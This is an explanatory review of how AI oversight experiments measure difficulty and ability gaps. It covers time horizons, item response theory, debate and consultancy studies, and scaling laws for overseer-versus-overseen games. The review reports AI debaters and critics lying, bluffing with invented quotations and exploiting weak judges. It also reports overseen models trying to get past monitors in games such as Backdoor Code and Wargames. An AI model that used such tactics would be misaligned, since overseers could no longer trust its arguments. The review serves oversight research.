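METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the human time of the tasks it completes half the time. A common way to estimate it fits the formula

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t,

where t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β). This is a form of IRT in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

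Because people supply the measurements, a task's difficulty can be measured before any model has solved it, but someone has to be able to finish the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four people attempt each of its 228 software tasks. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

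*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the trend.

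The assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty also fails in part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated how difficulty rises with human time from data on 26 AI systems. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An oversight protocol that worked equally well on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks might seem unaffected by difficulty only because the experiment had barely varied difficulty.

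Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line. They also cite studies in which the time humans took on a task was a poor predictor of AI success, on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modeling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The latest version of the measure appeared in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the horizon of recent models at about a working week and its doubling time at 3.6 months.

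According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to what oversight requires. The time a person needs for such tasks may be a poor measure of how hard they are for a model.

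### Rating an item without any responses

Raters can also estimate what an item demands by reading it. ADeLe, a 2025 method from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, uses rubrics for cognitive demands to build a profile of each AI system's capabilities. Separate ratings for each demand could show that two equally hard items are hard for different reasons, which a single difficulty value b can't show. Rating also works on an item nobody has solved, if the rater can tell what a solution would involve. For a research problem, that may be unclear until someone solves it.

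Language models could rate difficulty cheaply, but they tend to underrate hard items. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, July 2026) used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a college admission test of reading and writing, each labeled by the test as easy, medium or hard for students. The researchers asked models to predict the labels for a set of 217 questions.

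Without examples to guide it, GPT-5 rated 57% of the hard questions easy and the rest medium. GPT-5.4 recognized under 5% of the hard questions, whereas the older GPT-4.1 recognized 43% when set to minimize randomness. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models have a "curse of knowledge" and overlook what a student would find difficult. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student improved its ratings, but letting it reason for longer generally made them worse.

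A small language model trained on labeled questions predicted difficulty slightly better than the best large one, but only about 60% of its labels were right. A question's wording probably isn't enough to determine its difficulty, which also depends on who is answering. Training such a predictor also requires labeled examples, which for tasks beyond every judge would have to come from easier tasks.

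These questions were hard for students but mostly easy for the models, so the study gives a reason not to let a strong model decide which of its answers a weaker judge will find hard to check. It doesn't show that models underrate problems they can't solve themselves.

### Disagreement among judges

Researchers can also check how much several judges agree on a verdict. This needs no answer key and measures something closer to the difficulty of judging. *Jagged Judges* (August 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether agreement predicts how easily a judge can be talked out of a verdict. Nine models judged borderline examples in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was harmful or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then challenged each verdict, either with scripted objections or with another model that adapted its arguments over ten turns.

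The size of the majority among the nine initial verdicts best predicted how often judges changed their verdicts on an item. Larger majorities went with fewer changes in all 84 combinations of task and type of pressure, and the rank correlation averaged 0.59 in absolute value. The average was 0.42 for asking one judge the same question repeatedly and 0.37 for presenting opposing arguments in both orders.

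Scripted objections and the adaptive persuader often changed answers on different items, with correlations of only 0.33 to 0.40, so an item's vulnerability to persuasion is hard to express as a single number. Forecasting the effect of a stronger adviser would require data from several advisers of different strengths.

On tasks with known answers, about 70% of the verdict changes the adaptive persuader caused were away from the truth. A judge that starts out 70% accurate on a two-way choice and changes verdicts at random would produce the same figure, so the figure alone is not evidence that false arguments are more persuasive.

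Disagreement among the models is a useful sign that an item is hard, but agreement is weak evidence that it is easy. If a question is beyond all nine models, they may agree because they all make the same mistake. *Jagged Judges* included no mathematics or code, where a question can have a definite answer that every judge gets wrong.

### Putting harder items on an old scale

As models improve, researchers have to add harder items. An IRT scale fitted to the new models and items has its own origin and unit. *Linking* connects it to the old scale through anchor items, which appear in both experiments. Suppose ten anchors average 1.0 in difficulty on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one, whose zero is the average ability of a stronger group of models. If both scales use the same unit, adding 1.5 converts new values to old ones, so a new item with a difficulty of 2.0 has a difficulty of 3.5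 on the old scale.

If the units differ too, researchers can use b_old = A × b_new + B. A is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B makes the two averages match after conversion. The same conversion applies to abilities.

An anchor is informative only if some models in each group get it right and others get it wrong. After a large jump in capability, few items may meet that condition. Researchers can then include models of intermediate ability or build a chain of several smaller links. Random errors accumulate along a chain, so if each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, four links have a combined standard error of 0.4 logits.

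The difficulty of anchors can also drift. An item may get easier because its answer has leaked into training data, or because models now have a tool that solves it. Suppose two of the ten anchors become 3 logits easier. The anchors' average on the new scale falls by 0.6, so the conversion places every new model and every new item 0.6 logits too high. Researchers can compare how far each anchor has moved and drop any that have moved much more than the rest.

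This error would pair a protocol's effect, δ, with the wrong difficulty and so distort a trend across several experiments, though it doesn't change δ within any one experiment.

Changing the set of items can change the estimates even when the models stay the same. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues refitted their model to random subsets of the items, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.90 for 30% of the data, 0.74 for 50% and 0.95 for 70%. They regard this as stable, but the dip at 50% suggests that the result depends considerably on which items are included. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, and its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6.

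### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys are likely to be least reliable on the hardest items, because few people can check them and those people may disagree. A wrong key puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. If a share e of two-choice items have the wrong key, and the errors are unrelated to the judge's, a judge with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + p × (1 − 2e).

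If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%. On the IRT scale with a guessing floor of one half, its estimated ability would be only 2.2 logits above the items' difficulty. A judge that is right 99% of the time would score 94.1%, which is barely distinguishable from the perfect judge's score. A protocol that raised the judge's true accuracy by 20 points would appear to raise it by 18.

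The effect on trends can be worse. The next table assumes that key errors become more common as items get harder.

| Items | Wrong keys | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 99% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 5% | 95% | 86.0% |
| Hard | 15% | 85% | 78.0% |

The second judge is equally accurate at every level but appears to lose 11 points. Someone extrapolating this trend would predict a further fall caused entirely by errors in the keys. If experts can recheck a random sample of the hard items, researchers can estimate e and solve the formula for the judge's true accuracy. A score of 78% with e at 15% gives a true accuracy of (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 90%.

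Items with wrong answer keys collect at the hard end of a difficulty scale, just as they do among the questions a judge misses. If most models give the true answers, 50 such items in a dataset of 1,000 could make up half of the hardest tenth. Kordi and colleagues' hardest bins may contain some of these items. The Rasch model they used assumes that all items discriminate equally, so it can't produce the negative discrimination value that often reveals a wrong key.

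### Checking one claimed error at a time

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare models when nobody can write a reliable answer key. They also expect human difficulty labels to become meaningless at that point, because people won't be able to tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. In their method, *critique-resilient benchmarking*, AI critics look for errors in an answer, and people only check specific claims of error (*bounded verification*). A person who can't certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a claim of error that the verifier upholds within a fixed budget of effort.

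Each of eight language models wrote and answered one mathematics question on each of 44 topics, 352 questions in all. A question counted only if its author's answer survived criticism. Every other model then attempted the question, and the author had to accept each answer or point to an error. The two models could debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and then a panel of other models voted. If the panel was split, people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science judged the claim.

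Difficulty is estimated from which answers survive. The probability that an answer survives is σ(β − α − d), where β is the answering model's strength, α is the average difficulty of the author's questions, and d is how much harder or easier this question is than that average. This is Rasch's formula with the item's difficulty split into two parts. The fitted values correctly predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the fit, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome. The models' estimated strengths had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three conventional mathematics benchmarks.

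Marro and colleagues also tested whether a weak verifier would be enough. GPT-3.5, the weakest model at answering questions, agreed with the human verdicts 93% of the time, and replacing people with weak models barely changed the rankings. This suggests that checking a claimed error can be much easier than solving the problem.

The evidence for this is still limited. The published agreement rates are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from only 61 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Agreement could also be high because most claims deserved the same verdict. The human verifiers could use language models, so the two sets of verdicts may not be independent.

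An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. Before 2019, a false proof that no three cubes add up to 42 would have survived unless a critic found the bad step, because nobody knew the three numbers that would refute it. This could bias the difficulty scale on hard questions, where accuracy matters most. If critics miss more errors on harder questions, more wrong answers survive, and the fitted difficulty comes out too low. If a question is beyond every critic, all plausible answers to it might survive, and it would be rated among the easiest.

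Researchers could measure this bias on questions with trusted answer keys by counting how many wrong answers survive criticism at each level of difficulty. They could also add stronger critics and see whether they refute answers that earlier critics did not. Neither test covers subjects such as policy analysis, where a bad answer may contain no single error that anyone can point to.

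## Do hidden text, missing tools and weaker judges stand in for a real gap in ability?

An AI system far more capable than its overseer would know things the overseer doesn't, follow longer chains of reasoning, get results the overseer can't reproduce, and probably argue better. Experimenters have no such system to test against a trusted answer key, so they create a smaller gap, usually by taking something away from the judge.

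| Stand-in | Part of the real gap it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | The adviser knows facts that the judge doesn't | The judge could answer well after reading the text |
| Tools given only to the advisers | The adviser can get results that the judge can't | The judge may still understand the question and the result |
| A smaller judge model | The adviser knows more and reasons better | The two models often share blind spots, and the small one may struggle just to follow an argument |
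| A judge denied reasoning | The judge can't work the problem out for itself | The judge keeps its knowledge, but finds it harder to check claims as well as to solve problems |

Researchers can undo three of these handicaps by giving the same judge the text, the tool or the chance to reason. The change in its score then measures the handicap's effect. Nothing has been withheld from a small model, so researchers can only compare it with a different, larger model.

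### Text hidden from the judge

Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments that hid a text from the judge. Hiding the text is useful because it removes nearly all the questions a judge could answer without help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about old science fiction stories. Before each debate, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, and in 91% of debates both were between 45% and 55%.

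Most of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, belonged to New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the whole story. They could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story, so the judges were not just reading the story through the quotations.

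The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, largely because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Hiding the text from the judge gave GPT-4 knowledge it could have used to mislead the judge, but it lacked the skill to do so.

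*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 arguments and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive.

| Accuracy (%) in Khan and colleagues | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
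| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| Judge with the full text | 89 or more (published estimate) | 92.5 |

Human judges with debate came close to the estimated accuracy of people who had read the story. However, the experiment depended on a tool that checked quotations against the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without one, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story without the judge being able to tell. When they varied what the debaters could send, AI judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Debate seems to have worked here largely by getting the right passages to the judge.

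The gap between judge and debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment was unusual. The strongest AI judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so it had all the ability it needed and lacked only the text. A single good quotation could make up for the missing text, but not for an inability to follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own result would hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for gaps in reasoning and persuasion.

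### When the judge can see everything

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, debate improved on the judge alone on the three text datasets that hid an article from the judge, but the gains shrank or vanished on the five that hid nothing. GPT-3.5's gain as judge was barely significant (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro's result was not significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues consider these two judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the debater, which left no gap in ability.

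The datasets also differed in subject and difficulty, so hidden text may not explain the whole contrast. The study used one of them, the graduate-level science test GPQA, both with an explanatory article that only the debaters could read and with no article. Comparing these two versions would better isolate the effect of hidden text, but the study's significance tests pooled the datasets by type.

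*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a 2026 paper by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, argues that hidden information is a poor proxy for a gap in capability. A judge with all the relevant facts can still fall for a false argument that is too sophisticated for it to see through.

### Code debates before judges who can't program

Tools given only to the debaters are the least tested stand-in for a gap in ability. The calculators that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some advisers created little gap, because the judge could already solve most of the problems. A tool can also narrow the gap if the judge can rely on it, as Khan and colleagues' quotation checker did. They suggest that debates about mathematics might need simulators for the same purpose.

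A group at New York University tried to create a wider gap with computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which judges with no programming experience saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct one. AI models argued for the answers. The judges had a search engine, and in the second pilot the models had a step-by-step record of the program running. If a model was defending a wrong answer, another AI had altered the record to support it.

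| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Easier (HumanEval) | Harder (APPS) |
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Judges right with debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Judges right with consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These scores are weak evidence against debate, because ten judgments per cell can't distinguish 80% from 100%, and all five judges in a pilot saw the same four questions. The high score for consultancy is more informative. The experiment was meant to imitate an expert who can exploit a layperson's ignorance, and these consultants couldn't do that. For example, one program counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", so it returns 0 for the text "Hello world". A consultant assigned the answer 1 claimed that the program was applying an abstract, metaphorical standard, and the judge didn't believe it. Another judge found the answer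 by working through a program by hand, without needing the debate.

On easy programs, Claude 3 Opus usually knew the right answer and often refused to defend the wrong one or switched sides. It did this less on harder programs, but there the debater defending the right answer made more mistakes. The researchers needed programs hard enough for a lie to be plausible and easy enough for the honest side to argue correctly. They didn't find any that worked well, and they dropped the project in that form. The postmortem treats the setting as invalid and doesn't count the outcome as a negative result for debate.

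Newer models can argue correctly about much harder programs, so the upper limit on difficulty has probably risen. The lower limit depends on whether a model will lie well, which greater ability alone doesn't guarantee. The postmortem suggests using models without honesty training or training some specifically to mislead. It also suggests checking any experiment with a stand-in by measuring how often a lying consultant fools the judge. If that seldom happens, the consultant can't exploit the gap.

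### A smaller judge and a better critic

Pairing a large debater with a small judge creates a gap in ability without hiding anything from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argues that choosing models by their general benchmark scores captures a broader gap than removing a single advantage, because the gap then includes differences in abilities such as persuasion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed test of this stand-in.

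The smaller judge decided whether the debater's solution was correct, with or without comments from a critic, which was another copy of the debater. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 over open consultancy. The solving gap is the difference in log-odds between the two solve rates, treating all problems in a dataset as equally hard.

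| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Solving gap (logits) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 1.3 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 2.5 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 0.4 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 0.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

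The first three gains were statistically significant and the last two results were not. The solving gap doesn't explain the difference, because three code pairings had gaps of about half a logit and debate helped only one of them. The models' advantage at checking over solving doesn't explain it either, because the debater in all five pairings was better at telling whether a solution was right than at producing one.

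The gap between the critic's score and the judge's did separate the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones. The researchers measured how well the critic classified solutions as right or wrong, then subtracted the score the judge got when shown only the solution. The gap was clearly positive in the three successful pairings. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing, so those critics were little or no better than the judge at classifying solutions.

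This relationship is partly arithmetic, because the judges in the successful pairings ended up about as accurate as the critic. Their gain over judging alone therefore had to be close to the original gap in accuracy between critic and judge. The more informative finding is that the judges reached the critic's accuracy at all.

The judges in the failed pairings also checked solutions for themselves less often when a critic joined. Reviewers read samples of transcripts and recorded whether judges who reached a correct verdict had done this checking. In the successful pairings, the judges had done so at least 88% of the time, both with consultancy and with full debate. In the failed pairings, the rate fell from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B when a critic joined. These judges tended to summarize the criticism without testing it.

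*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of their own study, describes two cases that show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected requests only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tested n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

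In the other case, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0, which was the information the judge needed. The judge drew up a table that looked like a check but included a special rule for n = 0 that wasn't in the code, and it dismissed the warning with high confidence.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones they rejected barely changed. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, since removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts the same. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain on the two code pairings tested.

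Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a law. With three successes and two failures, a measure unrelated to success would rank all the successes above the failures by chance one time in ten, and considering several measures, as they did, makes such a match more likely. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability might explain the critics' advantage, the judges' checking and the gains. The researchers themselves describe the result as a capability threshold for the judge.

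An earlier study shows that results depend heavily on the setup. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, using smaller models such as GPT-5-mini as the debater and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Debate did worse in 11 conditions, the same in four and better in one. In half the conditions, the judge saw two solutions and could accept both, one or neither. When both of GPT-5-mini's programs were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate, apparently because it assumed that one of two confident opponents must be right.

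Showing the judge only the proposed solutions, without any arguments, worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition. Debate did better only on logic puzzles with a single proposer and a critic, a setup that resembles the later design. But the two studies differed in format, models, datasets and scoring, so it is unclear which change turned a mostly negative result into a mostly positive one.

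### Letting the advisers settle it

If a weak judge can't use an argument between experts, the experts might try to resolve it themselves. Jiang and colleagues tested this idea, which they call disagreement resolution, in July 2026. Two AI consultants look for the specific point where they disagree, examine the evidence and may change their answers. The judge sees the discussion and gives the verdict. In the paper's version of debate, by contrast, both consultants must defend their original answers throughout.

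The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two consultants had initially answered correctly. Accuracy averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate across 12 combinations of dataset, consultants and judge. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of them.

When Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by their unaided accuracy, disagreement resolution beat debate only for the weakest judge, by 6.3 points, and did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. That analysis covers only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution beat debate in all six combinations, by 21 points on average, so the choice of consultants mattered more than the judge's rank.

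The judge in this study, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have contributed little. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge adopted their answer more than 99% of the time. So the result mostly measured how often the consultants agreed on the correct answer. Adopting the stronger consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution, although an overseer might not know which consultant was stronger.

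With debate, judges scored no better on average than the 50% they would have got by choosing at random, since one of the two answers was always right. They had scored only 19.6% alone, but with more options to choose from. Narrowing the options to two can explain the whole rise.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally reliable and trying to find the truth, in which case letting them confer makes sense. But a consultant trying to mislead could pretend to be persuaded, or keep arguing until an honest partner gave in, and a judge that adopts any consensus would not notice. The experiment therefore reproduces a gap in ability but leaves out the conflict of interest that makes the gap dangerous.

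### A judge denied reasoning

Researchers can also weaken a judge without changing the model. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge and could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems itself. The model trained with debate peaked at 74.7%. That gap is about 0.4 logits, as small as the gaps in the code pairings above.

To widen the gap, they turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly work out the answers for itself. They compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the solver.

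The weakened judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest with both a critique and a rebuttal, and shortest with neither. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. The rebuttal, an extra turn from the stronger model, had added nothing with the normal judge, but it made up for much of what the weakened judge had lost. With the rebuttal, the model trained by the weakened judge was almost as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with a critique alone.

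The arguments themselves were less reassuring, because the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Without a rebuttal, the judge was easily swayed. With one, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the solver used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues consider adding the rebuttal a tentative success but say they had hoped for different tactics.

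Stopping a judge from reasoning before it answers is like giving a human reviewer too little time, so it fits the older idea of scalable oversight better than the problem of a reviewer who could never understand the answer. It also isn't always a handicap. The judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study normally answered without reasoning first, and letting them reason either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspected that weak judges trusted their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

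Some researchers have instead restricted the model being overseen. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) limited the reasoning of a model that had nearly mastered its mathematics problems, to leave it room to improve. In that study, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Restricting the stronger model narrows the gap in ability that oversight experiments are meant to imitate.

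### Do results carry over from one stand-in to another?

Results have carried over well between experiments that use the same stand-in, but the pattern changes across different stand-ins. Khan and colleagues' finding with hidden stories also held for other hidden articles, with different debaters and with most of the judges that Kenton and colleagues tried.

| Question | Hidden text | Smaller judge, nothing hidden | Judge denied reasoning, in training |
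|---|---|---|---|
| Does debate beat its baseline? | Yes, for all but weak judges | Sometimes | Yes |
| Do extra turns help? | No | No | Yes |
| Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate? | Yes | Little or no clear trend | Not tested |

Hidden text probably exaggerates the value of good debaters. A judge who can't see the story depends on them entirely, so better-chosen quotations lead directly to better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues gave this explanation in 2024 for why stronger debaters mattered more on hidden-article tasks. The different result for extra turns is harder to interpret, because the study with the weakened judge also trained its debaters and the others did not. Training may have taught those debaters to use the extra turn better.

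People and small models aren't reliable substitutes for each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated topics on which it was far more capable than either the human judges or the small model judge, Gemma-3-4B. Debate made the people more accurate and the small model less accurate, though the two started from very different levels. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than AI models under every protocol. The people tended to be underconfident and the models overconfident, and GPT-3.5's verdicts often depended on the order of the answers.

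A person overseeing a highly capable AI system would usually be a competent reader who lacks expertise. A small language model tends to have broad knowledge but poor control of its attention, so it may fail to benefit from a debate for reasons that wouldn't apply to the person.

Item response theory suggests a direct test. Researchers could handicap the judge in different ways on the same questions, adjusting each handicap until the judge's unaided accuracy was the same. If only the ability gap mattered, debate would have the same effect, δ, under every handicap. None of these experiments ran this test, but the code pairings suggest that the effect would differ. Two pairings had solving gaps of 0.4 logits, but debate added 14.0 points in one and 1.4 in the other.

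### Two readings of the mixed record

On a skeptical reading, debate helps mostly by giving the judge missing information. It works well when the debaters can quote a text the judge lacks, and its advantage shrinks when the judge isn't missing any information. Elasky and Nakasako's judges did about as well with bare solutions as with arguments, and Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better than chance when choosing between two defended answers. If so, the hidden-text results are weak evidence about a system whose advantage lies in reasoning, because it would have no decisive passage to quote.

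A more hopeful reading is that many of the failures happened because the models weren't yet capable enough for their roles. GPT-4 was bad at lying in 2023, small judges lost track of arguments, and some critics were no better than the judges they advised. In the May 2026 study, debate helped the three most capable pairings even though nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that their judges did poorly because developers had trained them to answer questions rather than weigh debates. Their later study found that much of debate's benefit emerged during training, which the earlier experiments had left out.

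The evidence fits a combination of the two better than it fits either alone. In the successful experiments, the debaters usually gave the judge something small that it could check. With hidden stories it was a verified quotation, in code an input that made the program fail, and in the logic puzzles an example grid that contradicted the proposed rule. This also explains how debate could help Gemini 3 Flash so much when it solved only 13% of the puzzles. Although it usually couldn't find the rule itself, it could test a proposed rule against a grid.

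The two readings predict different results when the judge can't assess the decisive point, such as a step in a proof that only a specialist could follow. On the skeptical reading, a better critic wouldn't help, but on the hopeful reading, it could break the step into smaller claims until the judge could check one. The code experiments can't show which reading is right, because every wrong program fails on some input that a critic can point to.

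## Do oversight results follow a trend as models get stronger?

Researchers can test what the two readings of the debate experiments imply about stronger models by running the same protocol with models of many strengths and looking for a trend. If they find one, they can try to extend it to systems that don't exist yet.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted such trends to 14 language models playing against each other. In each game, one model, the Guard, oversees another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. Models played both roles, and the researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

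### Elo ratings are Rasch abilities in other units

Engels and colleagues turned the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each model gets two ratings per game, E_G for its skill as the overseer and E_H for its skill as the overseen system, because a model that is good at catching deception may be bad at deceiving. The probability that the overseer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

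With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

This is the Rasch model with a different unit. Taking the log-odds of the formula gives

log[P / (1 − P)] = (E_G − E_H) × ln 10 / 400 = (E_G − E_H) / 173.7.

Dividing every Elo rating by 173.7 therefore turns the overseer's rating into an ability θ and the opponent's rating into a difficulty b, so the formula becomes P = σ(θ − b). The overseen system takes the place of the test question. A gap of 400 Elo points equals 2.3 logits, or odds of 10 to 1, and a protocol effect of one logit equals about 174 points.

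Elo also shares the Rasch model's assumptions. It uses only the difference between two ratings, so it can't represent an overseer that is unusually good against one particular opponent. It has no guessing floor either, which makes it a poor fit for debate. The formula predicts that a judge 400 points behind will win 9% of the time, but a judge that flips a coin wins 50%. With a floor of one half, the prediction would be 55%.

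### Tying skill in a game to general ability

Elo ratings within a game describe only the models that played it. To extend the results to other models, Engels and colleagues needed to relate skill in the game to a measure of general ability. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The study assumes that the relationship has three phases. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't play the game properly, so small improvements make no difference. Skill then rises in a straight line with general ability until a second level, g₂, above which the model gains nothing from being more able. If g is general ability and E is skill in the game,

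- E = E₁ when g is at most g₁,
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

The slope α measures how much a model's score in the game rises with its general ability. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 Arena points gains 50 points in the game. Engels and colleagues call this curve a double ReLU because it is the difference between two rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is a function used in neural networks that is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones.

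Engels and colleagues first tried the curve on a simple game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns advancing a count by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models read the rules and wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three phases. Once a model had found the winning strategy, more ability couldn't improve its play. Some weaker models departed from the curve, which the researchers suggest may be because Arena votes partly measure how pleasing a model's answers are.

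### The curves for four oversight games

The study then examined oversight in four games. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and voting. In debate, the overseer is the judge. The other two games, Backdoor Code and Wargames, are simulated security tests.

The last column of the table is a forecast of how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 Arena points above the overseer.

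| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen system's skill | Forecast success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Starts lower but rises more steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

The forecast for debate is less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by picking at random. A random player almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher forecast doesn't mean it does better.

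The forecasts depend on starting levels as well as slopes. Debate and Wargames have curves of similar shape, but their success rates differ by more than 40 points because their starting levels differ. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from general ability than its opponent does. If the overseers are people, only the opponent's curve matters much, since people won't become more able each time a new model appears.

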